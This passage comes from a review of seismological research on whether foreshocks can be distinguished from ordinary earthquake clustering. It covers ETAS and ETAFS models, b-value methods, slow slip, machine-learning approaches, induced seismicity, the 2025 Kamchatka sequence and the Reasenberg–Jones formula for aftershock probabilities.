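Fitting the model to a quiet period can also make its clustering too weak. Even fits to the same region can differ enough to reverse the result. With the two sets of Californian values compared earlier, a magnitude 5 earthquake directly triggers an average of either 0.011 or 0.044 larger ones. If 3% of real magnitude 5 earthquakes led directly to a larger one, such foreshocks would be much more common than the first set predicts and less common than the second predicts.

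Before testing a fitted model on foreshocks, researchers can check whether it predicts the right number of aftershocks. If it doesn't, its errors on foreshocks are poor evidence that foreshocks are more common than clustering predicts.

### A surplus in four regions

Lippiello and colleagues ran the test on earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more in catalogues from southern California, northern California, Italy and Japan. They counted an earthquake as a mainshock if no larger one struck within 100 km in the three days before it or the 12 hours after it. Its foreshocks were the earthquakes in the previous 12 hours within 2 km in California, 5 km in Italy or 10 km in Japan. Its aftershocks were the earthquakes within the same distances in the following 12 hours.

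They tried a wide range of ETAS parameters and kept those that reproduced the number of aftershocks. All of these produced too few foreshocks, in every region. Deleting simulated earthquakes that a real network would have missed reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it. Lippiello and colleagues explain that real networks miss foreshocks too, since a larger foreshock can hide smaller ones between it and the mainshock, so the deletions remove foreshocks as well as aftershocks.

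They also found that foreshocks in the real catalogues, unlike those in ETAS, spread over a wider area before larger mainshocks, much as aftershocks do. In ETAS, the distance between a foreshock and the mainshock it triggers depends on the foreshock's magnitude, which is usually small, so the mainshock's size should have little effect on the area. Refitting the model's parameters couldn't fix this, so it would be a more serious problem for ETAS than predicting too few foreshocks.

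However, the evidence for the wider area is disputed. Felzer and colleagues found no such growth in California, and neither did Seif and colleagues, who suspect that small samples explain the earlier reports of it by Lippiello's group. Large mainshocks are rare, and a small sample of distances can make the estimated spread too wide.

### Adding a preparatory phase

To account for the surplus, Lippiello and colleagues proposed the Epidemic-Type Aftershock and Foreshock Sequence (ETAFS) model. It starts with an ordinary ETAS catalogue and adds smaller earthquakes before some of the events in it. In the version that Prabowo and colleagues take from Petrillo and Lippiello (2021), the average number of extra foreshocks before an earthquake of magnitude $M$ is

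$$N_f(M) = K_f \, 10^{\alpha_f (M - m_0)},$$

with $K_f = 0.05$, $\alpha_f = 0.54$ and a smallest magnitude $m_0$ of 3. These values come from an earlier calibration to southern California. They give an average of 0.6 extra foreshocks before a magnitude 5 and about 7 before a magnitude 7, which directly triggers about 60 aftershocks in the same model. The extra foreshocks become more frequent towards the mainshock, following the Omori law in reverse, and must be smaller than it.

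The simulation uses the time and size of an earthquake that hasn't happened yet to place these foreshocks, as if the later event caused the earlier ones. Prabowo and colleagues avoid this problem by attributing the whole cluster to one instability, which produces both the foreshocks and the mainshock without the foreshocks triggering the mainshock.

Lippiello and colleagues found that ETAFS matched the number of foreshocks in all four regions and their distances from the mainshock. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because they chose the parameters to match the foreshock counts and gave foreshocks the same spread over the map as aftershocks. A better test, which they say is still needed, would be whether ETAFS forecasts later earthquakes more accurately than ETAS does.

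### Two tests in southern California

Seif and colleagues first tested whether ETAS could reproduce the aftershocks in catalogues for southern California, northern California and Italy, using earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more. In northern California and Italy, no version they tried matched the aftershock counts in more than 55% of cases, so they did not test foreshocks there. In southern California, the best version matched them in 77% of cases when aftershocks were counted in fixed windows.

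They simulated 1,000 catalogues with that version. For each real mainshock, they calculated how often a simulated mainshock had at least as many foreshocks. They combined these probabilities into one score for the whole group of mainshocks and compared it with the scores of simulated groups. They ran 128 tests, one for each combination of four classes of mainshock size, four minimum foreshock magnitudes and eight windows.

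The real catalogue had a significant surplus at the 5% level in 110 of the tests, whereas chance alone would produce about six. The 110 results are far from independent, since a foreshock within 3 km and three days is also within 40 km and ten days. But a surplus that appears with so many definitions is unlikely to come from one unlucky choice of window.

For mainshocks of magnitude 6 or more, the estimated surplus was between 1 and 12 foreshocks of magnitude 2.5 or more. The range is wide because only six such mainshocks remained after Seif and colleagues removed probable aftershocks of other earthquakes. The six had 2, 2, 12, 0, 7 and 10 foreshocks within three days and 10 km.

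The choice of ETAS version may explain part of the surplus. In the basic version, a magnitude 2.5 earthquake directly triggers 0.46 others on average. In the version Seif and colleagues used, it triggers only 0.038, because more of the triggering comes from large earthquakes. With their parameters, smaller earthquakes would directly trigger about 85% of magnitude 6 earthquakes in the basic version but only about a third in the one they used. That version fits the aftershocks of moderate and large earthquakes better, but it may underestimate triggering by the small earthquakes that make up most foreshocks. Seif and colleagues accept that a model with different parameters might explain the foreshocks they found.

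Asher, Havlin and colleagues (2023), in *Increased earthquake rate prior to mainshocks*, instead counted earthquakes across all of southern California. They used earthquakes of at least magnitude 1 from the detailed 2008 to 2017 catalogue that Trugman and Ross had analysed. After each large earthquake, they excluded all earthquakes until the regional rate returned to its average, so that they wouldn't mistake aftershocks for foreshocks of a later mainshock. They compared the three days before each mainshock with 1,000 randomly chosen three-day windows.

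Of 89 mainshocks of magnitude 4 or more, 10 followed a three-day period with at least as many earthquakes as the busiest 5% of random windows. Chance would produce four or five. High earthquake rates before mainshocks were generally less common in simulated ETAS catalogues, but Asher and colleagues simulated only ten catalogues, which give at best a rough idea of how much the result could vary.

The effect almost disappeared in a catalogue for 1981 to 2019 with a minimum magnitude of 2.5, where about 6% of mainshocks reached the same level. Asher and colleagues attribute this to the small earthquakes missing from that catalogue. But the two catalogues also cover different periods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum magnitude.

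### From 72% to 19%

Trugman and Ross reported foreshocks before 72% of mainshocks, but this doesn't show that foreshocks are more common than ETAS predicts. They compared the activity before each mainshock with a constant local background rate, and ETAS also predicts that activity before mainshocks will often be above that rate. The high share therefore shows only that earthquakes cluster, which both sides accept.

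Assuming a constant baseline rate can also make normal variation look significant. Suppose the area around a future mainshock averages 10 small earthquakes every 20 days. If they occur independently at a constant rate, only 1.4% of 20-day windows will have 18 or more. Now suppose half the windows are quiet, averaging 4, and half are busy, averaging 16. The overall average is still 10, but about 17% of windows will have 18 or more, so a test that assumes a constant rate would find "significant" activity before about one in six randomly chosen dates.

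This is why the share fell when Van den Ende and Ampuero analysed the same catalogue with a different statistical test and then allowed the background to vary. Moutote and colleagues re-examined those results in *Reassessing Foreshock Activity in Southern California* (2021), using ETAS as the baseline so that the expected rate rose after every earthquake. Only 10 of 53 mainshocks (19%) had more activity beforehand than ETAS could explain.

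The share of mainshocks with foreshocks also depends on which earthquakes are counted as mainshocks. In *Effect of Mainshock Selection, Earthquake Catalog and Definition on Foreshock Rate Estimates*, Khan, Werner and colleagues (2025) found that aftershocks of large earthquakes have more foreshocks than other earthquakes do, so counting many of them as mainshocks raises the share. Across several methods, 20–23% of mainshocks had foreshocks in the standard catalogue and 23–27% in more detailed ones, a far smaller difference than Trugman and Ross found. In *Are we really seeing more foreshocks with enhanced catalogs?*, a summary of this study, Chen notes that assuming a constant background rate produces the highest estimates and makes them most sensitive to the choice of catalogue.

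| Study | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trugman and Ross, standard catalogue | Constant local rate | 46% of mainshocks |
| Trugman and Ross, detailed catalogue | Constant local rate | 72% of mainshocks |
| Van den Ende and Ampuero | Different statistical test | 33% of mainshocks |
| Van den Ende and Ampuero | Background that varies over time | 18% of foreshock sequences unexplained |
| Moutote and colleagues | ETAS | 19% of mainshocks |
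| Khan and colleagues, preferred method | Past activity, allowing for variation | About 25% of mainshocks |

Only the 19% figure directly measures foreshock activity beyond what ETAS predicts. The preferred estimate of 25% is the share of mainshocks preceded by unusually high activity, and ordinary triggering may explain some of that activity.

Some of the unexplained cases may be swarms, which ETAS describes poorly when its background rate is constant over time. Manganiello, Herrmann and Marzocchi also found sequences in southern California that ETAS could not explain, but mostly before smaller mainshocks and in areas of high heat flow, where swarms often occur. Shearer and Chen report that common triggering models do not reproduce California's foreshock rate or its swarm-like activity well.

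Even a surplus outside those areas wouldn't prove that slow slip or another preparation process caused it. In simulations of complex fault networks, ordinary triggering can be more productive before a mainshock than after it. The mainshock uses up many of the faults that were close to breaking, and its aftershocks spread into areas with fewer faults. ETAS leaves out this difference, so triggering alone could produce more foreshocks than ETAS predicts.

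### The case that the tests are too easy to fail

Zhuang argues in a 2020 conference abstract, *Testing foreshock hypothesis against the ETAS model*, that studies reporting special foreshocks have used ETAS models with clustering that is too weak or biased parameters. The short delay in the Omori law and the distance scale for triggered earthquakes are especially hard to estimate when earthquakes are missing from the data. Both parameters describe what happens close to a recent earthquake, where seismic networks miss the most earthquakes and where many foreshock studies look.

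The abstract also requires anyone rejecting ETAS to show that no ETAS simulation can reproduce the observed foreshocks. Showing that ETAS fails with one set of parameters is not enough, especially if it gets only the number of foreshocks wrong.

This standard is reasonable in that a poor fit shouldn't count against the whole model, but nobody can simulate every possible set of parameters. It would be fairer to require that the same parameters reproduce both foreshocks and aftershocks. Lippiello and colleagues come close to meeting this requirement, since they searched widely and kept only parameters that matched the aftershocks. Their result on distances would also answer the objection about numbers if other researchers could confirm it.

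In their July 2026 review, Zhuang and Sornette conclude that clustering explains most foreshock behaviour without a separate preparation process. They include the 2019 study by Lippiello and colleagues among those whose results seem to depend on the method. They cite the problems listed in Zhuang's abstract and add that some researchers fitted ETAS to quiet periods.

Zhuang also points out that ETAS links foreshocks to Båth's law and gives realistic values for both. Zhuang therefore finds it hard to believe that a separate mechanism could produce foreshocks without changing the rest of the clustering. This argument makes a large separate group of foreshocks less plausible, but it can't rule out a modest surplus, because ETAFS adds foreshocks without changing how ETAS produces aftershocks.

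### Foreshocks that declustering misses

The way researchers group earthquakes can also make counts wrong. Prabowo and colleagues tested the standard and reversed forms of nearest-neighbour declustering on 1,000 simulated catalogues from ETAS and 1,000 from ETAFS. The reversed form uses the later earthquake's magnitude, which is equivalent to running the catalogue backwards and applying the standard formula.

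In both models, the reversed method did better mainly for small foreshocks of small mainshocks. For larger earthquakes, the two methods gave similar results, and the standard method was sometimes slightly better. Both methods separated background earthquakes from triggered ones in almost the same way and found nearly the same mainshocks. They differed mainly in which earlier earthquakes they linked to each mainshock.

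In the real catalogue for southern California, the reversed method found up to 30–40% more foreshocks in some magnitude classes, and at least one foreshock for a larger share of mainshocks at every size. These higher counts don't favour either hypothesis. Although the reversed method suits foreshocks that depend on the coming mainshock, as they would under a preparation process, it also found more foreshocks in the ETAS catalogues, where no such process exists.

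The bias has a limited effect on a test that compares real and simulated catalogues. If the standard method misses a third of the foreshocks in both, the ratio between them stays the same. But the share it misses depends on the sizes of the earthquakes, and may also depend on what produced the foreshocks, so the errors might not cancel exactly. Seif and colleagues found a significant surplus of foreshocks in 81% of their tests that used nearest-neighbour declustering and 86% of those that used fixed windows. A bias specific to declustering is therefore unlikely to explain their whole result.

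### Why a surplus may not identify any foreshock

If ETAS predicted an average of two foreshocks per mainshock and the real average were three, the difference would be easy to detect with 100 mainshocks. But a single mainshock with three foreshocks would be unremarkable in either case. If the counts vary as independent random events do, 32% of mainshocks in the model would have three or more foreshocks, compared with 58% of real ones. Even if one of the three foreshocks were "extra", we couldn't tell which one from the count.

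Lippiello and colleagues found their surplus of foreshocks only by combining many sequences. In their fitted model, fewer than eight foreshocks above magnitude 2 occur, on average, within 10 km on the day before a magnitude 7 earthquake. They expect so few foreshocks to look like isolated bursts, without the steady acceleration seen in the averages.

An alarm based on Asher and colleagues' result would also perform poorly. High activity was about twice as common before mainshocks as at random times, a likelihood ratio of about 2. With 89 mainshocks in ten years, the chance of one somewhere in southern California in any three days is about 7%. After high activity it would rise to about 15%, so most alarms would still be false.

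A surplus of foreshocks could raise the chance of a larger earthquake, and by a greater factor for much larger ones. With the southern Californian values that Prabowo and colleagues use, a magnitude 5 has about a 1.1% chance of directly triggering a larger earthquake in ETAS. In ETAFS, it also has about a 0.9% chance of being one of the extra foreshocks, which brings the total to about 2%. For a following earthquake of magnitude 7 or more, the chance rises from about 1 in 11,500 to about 1 in 1,100, because larger mainshocks have more extra foreshocks in ETAFS. Forecasters could use these higher odds without identifying a particular foreshock, but the odds depend on the surplus being real and on the fitted values holding for the largest earthquakes.

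The calculation gives every magnitude 5 earthquake the same odds. To do better, a forecaster would have to distinguish the extra foreshocks from ordinary earthquakes before the mainshock. Lippiello and colleagues acknowledge that ETAFS currently can't readily be used for forecasting because of this requirement.

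## Looking for a sign that separates foreshocks from other small quakes

Seismologists have searched for a sign that identifies foreshocks before the mainshock, examining seismic waves, the mix of magnitudes, the shape of clusters and slow movement on the fault. Most positive results come from studies of past sequences that ended in a large earthquake. Few studies count how often the same feature appears when nothing larger follows.

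### Waveforms

Seismologists use seismograms to estimate an earthquake's size, its stress drop (how much the stress on the fault falls when it slips), and how much of the released energy leaves as seismic waves. If fluids or slow slip are weakening a fault, its small earthquakes might have unusual values of either of the last two.

This may have happened before the magnitude 6.1 L'Aquila earthquake in central Italy in 2009. Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues (2026), in *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization*, cite earlier work that found a few months of small earthquakes with low stress drops, then a short phase in which small earthquakes radiated unusually little energy. But this is one sequence, and estimates of the same earthquake's stress drop can differ several-fold between methods.

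Seismologists know of no waveform feature that marks foreshocks in general. Zaccagnino, Vallianatos and colleagues write in *Are Foreshocks Fore‐Shocks?* (2024) that nobody has shown that foreshocks have a different physical mechanism from other earthquakes. Satoshi Ide (2019) compared earthquakes in the subduction zone off northeastern Japan and found many large ones whose waveforms began almost exactly like those of small ones nearby. If a large earthquake often looks like a small one even as it starts, a separate small earthquake days earlier is unlikely to show that a large one will follow.

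### A falling b-value

The b-value has a clearer physical basis. In laboratory experiments, rock under higher stress produces a larger share of big fractures, which means a lower b-value. A mainshock relieves stress on its fault, so the b-value of its aftershocks should rise. If it falls instead, the fault may still be highly stressed and a larger earthquake may follow.

Laura Gulia and Stefan Wiemer turned this idea into a traffic light in *Real-time discrimination of earthquake foreshocks and aftershocks* (2019). After an earthquake of about magnitude 6 or more, they estimate the b-value near its fault and compare it with $b_0$, the value for the same area beforehand:

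$$\Delta = 100\% \times \frac{b - b_0}{b_0}.$$

The light is green if $\Delta$ is at least +10%, red if it is −10% or lower, and yellow in between. The green threshold reflects earlier studies, in which the b-value of ordinary aftershocks was typically 10–30% above the background. The red threshold is set at the same distance below the background but is based on much less data, because few well-recorded large earthquakes have led to larger ones.

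In the 2016 sequences in central Italy and Kumamoto, Japan, the b-value fell after the first large earthquake and rose after the larger one that followed. Gulia and Wiemer report that the traffic light classified 58 sequences with 95% accuracy. However, if 5% of earthquakes lead to a larger one, a light that was always green would also be right 95% of the time.

A more useful measure is how often a larger earthquake follows a red light. Suppose red appears in 80% of sequences that lead to a larger earthquake and 10% of those that don't. If the initial chance of a larger earthquake is 5%, a red light would raise it to about 30%. That would be a valuable warning, but about 70% of red lights would still be false alarms.

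Random variation alone can turn the light red. For a complete catalogue, the usual estimate is

$$b = \frac{\log_{10} e}{\bar{m} - m_0},$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average magnitude and $m_0$ the smallest. Its standard error is about $b/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ earthquakes. With 50 earthquakes, the estimate will be at least 10% too low about one time in five. With 400, this happens about 1.5% of the time.

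Missing small earthquakes are a more serious problem because they bias the estimate downward. If a sequence has a true b-value of 1 and the network misses half of the earthquakes between magnitude 3 and 3.5, an estimate from all recorded earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more would be about 0.78. That is low enough for a red light, although the true mix of magnitudes hasn't changed. Gaps like this are realistic in the first hour after a magnitude 7 earthquake. Raising the minimum magnitude avoids them but leaves fewer earthquakes, which makes the estimate noisier.

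Nicholas van der Elst proposed a way around this in 2021. The method uses only earthquakes that are larger than the one recorded just before them. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, these increases in magnitude have the same distribution as the magnitudes themselves, so their average also gives the b-value:

$$b^+ = \frac{\log_{10} e}{\overline{m_{i+1} - m_i}}, \qquad m_{i+1} > m_i.$$

A network that has just detected one earthquake would probably also detect a larger one that followed soon afterwards, so gaps in the catalogue have much less effect.

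The 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes in California were a good test of the traffic light, because a magnitude 6.4 came about a day and a half before a magnitude 7.1. Gulia, Wiemer and Vannucci (2020) found that the b-value dropped 23% below the background after the first earthquake and rose 26% above it after the second. It had also risen, by 29%, after a magnitude 5.8 in the same area in 1995, which no larger earthquake followed. But Dascher-Cousineau, Lay and Brodsky (2020) found that the Ridgecrest result depended strongly on expert judgements, such as which area to include. When they varied these choices within reasonable limits, the light was most often ambiguous.

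They also tested the method on Puerto Rico, where a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck in January 2020. The b-value dropped beforehand, as the method predicts, but it was still low more than a month afterwards, when it should have risen. Zaccagnino and colleagues are even more sceptical. They attribute most changes in b-value over time to artefacts, and used a single value for all of southern California.

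### The size and spread of a cluster

A forecaster can measure the number, rate and area of small earthquakes in a cluster. If a large earthquake needs a large preparation zone, the cluster before it might be unusually wide or active.

Zaccagnino and colleagues tested this on more than 40,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more in the southern California catalogue for 1981 to 2022. They found 5,486 clusters and analysed those with at least five earthquakes before the largest one. They called the earlier earthquakes foreshocks if the largest reached magnitude 4.5 and a swarm if it didn't, which is a looser use of "swarm" than usual. They left the largest earthquake out of the comparison because a forecaster wouldn't have seen it yet.

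Researchers compared 15 features of foreshock clusters and other clusters of small earthquakes, counting a difference as significant only if its p-value was 0.001 or less. Eight features differed significantly. Foreshock clusters had more earthquakes, covered larger areas, released more energy and had more varied magnitudes. The clusters did not differ significantly in how long they lasted or how many earthquakes they had per unit of area and time. Magnitudes also did not tend to increase as the largest earthquake approached.

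Some of the differences come from the definitions. If the largest earthquake in a cluster is a magnitude 3.5, all the earlier ones must be between 2.5 and 3.5. Before a magnitude 5.5, they can range from 2.5 to 5.5, so their magnitudes will probably vary more and they may release much more energy. Clusters with more earthquakes are also more likely to include a large one. If $b = 1$, each earthquake has a 1% chance of reaching magnitude 4.5, so the chance of including one that large is about 6% for a cluster of six and about 39% for a cluster of 50. Clusters with large mainshocks will therefore tend to have more earthquakes even if every magnitude is random.

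With enough clusters, even a small difference between two groups' averages becomes statistically significant when the groups overlap almost completely, so a small p-value also doesn't mean that a feature is good at telling them apart. Zaccagnino and colleagues conclude that foreshocks are hard to distinguish from swarms before the largest earthquake happens, and that the term "foreshock" has little justification.

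They suggest that the area of a wide cluster may still indicate how large an earthquake is possible, though not when it will happen. If a large volume of rock is close to failure, it can produce both more small earthquakes and a larger mainshock, even if the small ones don't trigger the large one.

Results from Oklahoma and Kansas support this idea. In *Basement Fault Activation before Larger Earthquakes in Oklahoma and Kansas*, Park and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to find small earthquakes missing from earlier catalogues, which revealed unmapped faults. Over a decade, 60 faults had earthquakes above magnitude 4, and PreventionWeb reports that tiny earlier earthquakes could have revealed 48 of those faults (80%). But once a cluster was long enough to host a larger earthquake, the chance of one within a year was only about 5%, though that is nearly ten times the chance estimated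 from the Gutenberg–Richter law and earlier activity. Park suggests a proportionate response, in which regulators ask operators to place more seismometers around a worrying cluster.

### Slow slip

In slow slip, part of a fault slides over hours, days or months without strong shaking. The sliding adds stress to nearby locked parts of the fault and could set off both foreshocks and a mainshock. Satellite positioning stations can measure the resulting ground movement. Repeating earthquakes are indirect evidence of slow slip, because a small patch of fault can break again and again as the fault around it creeps.

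Before the magnitude 7.6 Izmit earthquake in Turkey in 1999, a series of small earthquakes struck close to where the main rupture would begin. Bouchon and colleagues (2011) found that these earthquakes had very similar waveforms and became more frequent over the last 44 minutes, and concluded that slow slip was driving them. Ellsworth and Bulut (2018) located the same foreshocks more precisely and found that they had broken neighbouring patches of the fault, each adding stress to the next, which fits the cascade hypothesis instead.

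The evidence is stronger for the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. Kato and colleagues (2012) found that foreshocks moved towards its epicentre at 2 to 10 km a day in two episodes, one starting in mid-February and the other after the magnitude 7.3 shock on 9 March. Some were repeating earthquakes, which suggests that slow slip was moving with them. Seafloor pressure gauges also recorded slow slip in February 2011. But Ito and colleagues (2013) found a similar episode in the same region in November 2008, more than two years before the great earthquake.

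The magnitude 8.1 Iquique earthquake in Chile on 1 April 2014 followed about eight months of earthquake bursts and slow slip, according to Karimpouli and colleagues. The most prominent slow slip began with a magnitude 6.7 foreshock two weeks before the mainshock. Foreshocks that large also move the ground, which makes the slow slip hard to measure separately. The same region had earthquakes above magnitude 6 in 2008 and 2009 that did not lead to a major rupture.

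The two hypotheses may not be mutually exclusive. Martinez Garzon and Poli reviewed the evidence from 33 sequences, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 9.0, in *Cascade and pre-slip models oversimplify the complexity of earthquake preparation in nature* (2024). As their title indicates, they think both models are too simple. A laboratory study published in *Nature* in May 2026 found that foreshocks directly influence how a larger rupture begins, according to Université Côte d'Azur's *When Small Tremors Trigger Major Earthquakes* (2026). If slow slip and foreshocks affect each other, evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

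The main problem with using slow slip for forecasting is that it is common. In parts of the Cascadia subduction zone, off the northwest coast of North America, it recurs about every 14 months. The last great earthquake there was in 1700. Researchers discovered these episodes around the turn of this century, and an alarm raised at each one since then would have been false every time.

In *The precursory phase of large earthquakes* (2023), Bletery and Nocquet looked for a more specific sign in satellite positioning data from the two hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each of 3,026 station records, they measured movement in the direction that slip at the earthquake's starting point would produce, then added the records together. The total increased faster and faster over about two hours, as if the faults had begun to slip slowly before they broke.

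Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard soon challenged this result. Nearby stations share some errors, partly because they use the same satellites, and adding their records together can make those errors look like real movement. When Bradley and Hubbard removed the shared errors, the signal disappeared. Even if the signal is real, current instruments are not precise enough to detect it before an individual earthquake. The method also uses the location of the coming earthquake to decide which direction of movement to look for.

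### Patterns found by machine learning

A computer can look for combinations of features instead of testing one at a time. Társilo Girona of the University of Alaska Fairbanks, working with Kyriaki Drymoni, developed a method that found widespread low-level unrest before two large earthquakes in Alaska and California (Boyce, 2024). Girona suggested that such unrest could give the public days or months of warning. But two successes in hindsight can't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

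Karimpouli and colleagues published a more detailed study in *Nature Communications* in 2026. They grouped related earthquakes into "families" using nearest-neighbour distances. For each family they calculated about 100 features, covering its b-value, its rate of earthquakes, how closely it clustered in space and time, and how much strain it released. They then used the K-means algorithm to sort families with similar features into categories, without giving it any information about which families came before a large earthquake. Afterwards, they ranked the categories from stable to "critical" by how concentrated and active they were.

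They applied the method to three earthquakes with known foreshock activity and two harder cases.

| Earthquake | Most critical category before it | Similar activity at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, 2023 (magnitude 7.8) | Appeared over the last eight months | One small family in 2018 |
| L'Aquila, Italy, 2009 (6.1) | Appeared over about three months | Small, short families in 2006–2007 |
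| Iquique, Chile, 2014 (8.1) | Appeared in the last two weeks | None described |
| Amatrice, Italy, 2016 (6.2) | None, but activity became more concentrated in the last two months | The same change in earlier months and years |
| Noto, Japan, 2024 (7.5) | None in the final months | Aftershocks of a magnitude 6.2 in May 2023 |

The method therefore found a distinctive pattern in the three cases where researchers already knew of one. The pattern is still hard to interpret. At Noto, the most critical families were the immediate aftershocks of a magnitude 6.2 earthquake, and the magnitude 7.5 struck about eight months later. Karimpouli and colleagues count Noto as a case without a critical phase, because activity had returned to a more stable category by then. But an observer in May 2023 would have seen the critical category without knowing whether to expect a larger earthquake in days, in months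 or not at all.

The researchers also tried to imitate real-time use. They fitted the categories to the early part of each catalogue, then moved forward and checked whether new families needed an extra category. For Kahramanmaraş, they fitted the categories to data from 2017 to 2019, and the need for a fourth category rose sharply from mid-2022. The same measure rose about a month before L'Aquila and two weeks before Iquique, but did not rise before Amatrice or Noto. This is a better test than sorting the whole catalogue at once, but the researchers still knew how each sequence had ended. An expert also has to judge whether a new category is dangerous.

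The catalogues are also too short to show how common false alarms are. The three successful cases cover about 18 years in total. Suppose the pattern appeared in each region once every 20 years on average without a large earthquake following. The 18 years of records would still have about a 41% chance of containing no false alarms. At that rate, if large earthquakes struck each region once every 200 years and the pattern always came before them, ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

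It is also unclear how much the method adds to ETAS, which already uses clustering. Karimpouli and colleagues could reproduce similar categories for Kahramanmaraş and L'Aquila from a few clustering features alone. Zhuang and Sornette measure how much information a forecast gains over a simpler one. For a single earthquake, the gain is

$$G = X \ln\frac{p}{p^*} + (1 - X)\ln\frac{1 - p}{1 - p^*},$$

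where $X$ is 1 if a larger earthquake follows and 0 if it doesn't. Here $p$ can be the chance given by the new forecast and $p^*$ the chance given by ETAS.

Suppose that ETAS gives each of 1,000 small earthquakes a 1% chance of leading to a larger one, and that 10 of them do. A new sign appears in 100 of the small earthquakes, including 5 of those 10. A forecaster who uses the sign would give those 100 a 5% chance and the rest about 0.6%. This would remove about 9% of the uncertainty in the ETAS forecast (5.2 of 56 units). That would be a real advance, even though the sign misses half of the larger earthquakes and 95% of its alarms are false. A sign that only reflects the clustering already included in ETAS would not improve the forecast.

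The method grew out of laboratory experiments, where researchers can produce many large slips on the same fault and watch what comes before each one. Real faults may be less orderly. *Exploring the Increasing Prevalence of Swarms and Foreshocks in Tiny Earthquakes* (Morioka, Shearer and Fan, 2026) notes that foreshocks are much rarer in standard catalogues than in some laboratory experiments, although more sensitive catalogues find more of them. Karimpouli says in GFZ's *Hidden seismicity patterns before large earthquakes uncovered* that the method is a tool for recognising when a fault system is behaving unusually, but doesn't allow deterministic prediction.

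### Earthquakes caused by fracking

Fracking is an easier case in some ways, because engineers know when and where they are injecting fluid and can stop. The fluid raises the pressure in small spaces in the rock, which makes it easier for nearby faults to slip. Stanford News (2017) reported research suggesting that small earthquakes at fracking sites might indicate larger ones to come.

*Tiny tremors can’t always warn when fracking will trigger a bigger quake* (Gramling, August 2026) reports on a study of 70,000 earthquakes. Tiny tremors often came before the larger earthquakes linked to fracking and could serve as a signal to halt injection, but some larger earthquakes came without this warning. An operator needs to know how likely a larger earthquake is once tremors occur, which can't be read from how often larger earthquakes had tremors before them.

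A false alarm is less disruptive at an injection site than in a city, because a company can pause injection without anyone evacuating. But pausing makes the alarm harder to evaluate. If no larger earthquake follows, the pause may have prevented one, or none may have been coming. Operators could learn more by comparing similar wells with different rules for pausing.

In *Elevated in-situ Vp/Vs preceding M > 3 hydraulic-fracturing induced earthquakes*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for pressure changes by measuring the ratio of compressional to shear seismic wave speeds, which can rise when fluid pressure rises. In China's southern Sichuan Basin, this ratio was high before earthquakes above magnitude 3. The preprint *Elevated in-situ Vp/Vs preceding hydraulic-fracturing-induced earthquakes* reports that several days without earthquakes came between the high ratio and the larger earthquake.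 An operator waiting for more small tremors could conclude during those days that the danger had passed. As with the tremors, the ratio's usefulness as a warning depends on how often it rises without a larger earthquake following.

### Kamchatka, July 2025

On 20 July 2025 a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, with several others above magnitude 6 within about an hour. The area's history left it unclear to an observer that day whether a larger one would follow. A magnitude 9.0 had struck the same stretch of the plate boundary in 1952, so a great earthquake was clearly possible there. But the plates had moved only about 6 metres towards each other since then, which might have seemed too little to produce another.

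Recent experience was reassuring, because no larger earthquake had followed within weeks of either the magnitude 7.0 nearby in August 2024 or the magnitude 7.8 farther north in 1997. The USGS figure of 5% for any larger earthquake within a week, combined with a b-value of 1, gives a chance of about 1 in 500 for a magnitude 8.8 or more. Such earthquakes strike Kamchatka roughly once a century, so the chance in any given week is normally about 1 in 5,000, and the magnitude 7.4 had raised it about tenfold.

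The magnitude 8.8 struck late on 29 July (UTC), nearly ten days after the magnitude 7.4 and too late to fall within a one-week forecast. The magnitude 7.4 could be called a foreshock only after this larger quake. The magnitude 8.8 began a few tens of kilometres from the earlier shock and broke several hundred kilometres of the plate boundary, much of which had also broken in 1952.

The first shock's position near the starting point of the great rupture looks significant only in hindsight. Aftershocks and any larger earthquakes they trigger usually lie close to the first shock, so the position would have been much the same if the next earthquake had been a magnitude 5. The overlap with the 1952 rupture explains where a great earthquake could happen, but not when, because it had applied equally to every week for 73 years.

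The other proposed signs would also need a comparison with similar earthquakes. Faults often creep for weeks after a magnitude 7, so slow slip between the two shocks would not by itself distinguish Kamchatka. A low b-value would be hard to trust because the earthquakes were offshore and the seismometers were mostly on land. Under the detection formula from the earlier simulations, a network would still miss half of the magnitude 3.9 earthquakes an hour after a magnitude 7.4, and stations far from the source would probably miss more. A fair test would apply the same measurements, with the same settings, to the earthquakes of 1997 and 2024 and to other large subduction earthquakes that were not followed by a larger one.

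## Estimating and announcing the chance of a larger earthquake

Seismologists can't reliably recognise a foreshock before the larger earthquake happens, but they can estimate the chance of a larger one from how often similar earthquakes have been followed by larger ones. They don't need to decide whether the latest earthquake is a foreshock to do this. The chance is usually small, and officials have to decide what to tell the public about it.

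### The Reasenberg–Jones formula

Paul Reasenberg and Lucile Jones published a method in 1989 that the USGS still uses. They call the earthquake that has just happened the mainshock, whatever follows it. If its magnitude is $M_m$, the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude $M$ or more per day, $t$ days later, is

$$\lambda(t, M) = 10^{\,a + b(M_m - M)}\,(t + c)^{-p}.$$

This combines the Gutenberg–Richter and Omori laws, and $a$ sets how many aftershocks a sequence produces. Adding up the rate over a period gives the expected number $N$ of such earthquakes, and the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-N}$.

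Reasenberg and Jones fitted the formula to 62 Californian sequences from 1933 to 1987. Their "generic California" values are $a = -1.67$, $b = 0.91$, $p = 1.08$ and $c = 0.05$ days.

For an earthquake at least as large as the first, $M = M_m$, so the first factor is $10^{-1.67}$, or 0.0214. Over a week that starts about 15 minutes after the first earthquake, the time factor adds up to 4.96. The expected number of such earthquakes is therefore 0.106, which gives a 10.1% chance of at least one. Each extra unit of magnitude divides the expected number by about 8, so the chance of an earthquake at least one unit larger is 1.3%, and the chance of one at least two units larger is 0.16%.

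| Following earthquake | Week starting 15 minutes later | Week starting one day later | Week starting seven days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than one unit smaller | 58% | 28% | 9.5% |
| At least as large | 10% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| At least one unit larger | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| At least two units larger | 0.16% | 0.06% | 0.02% |

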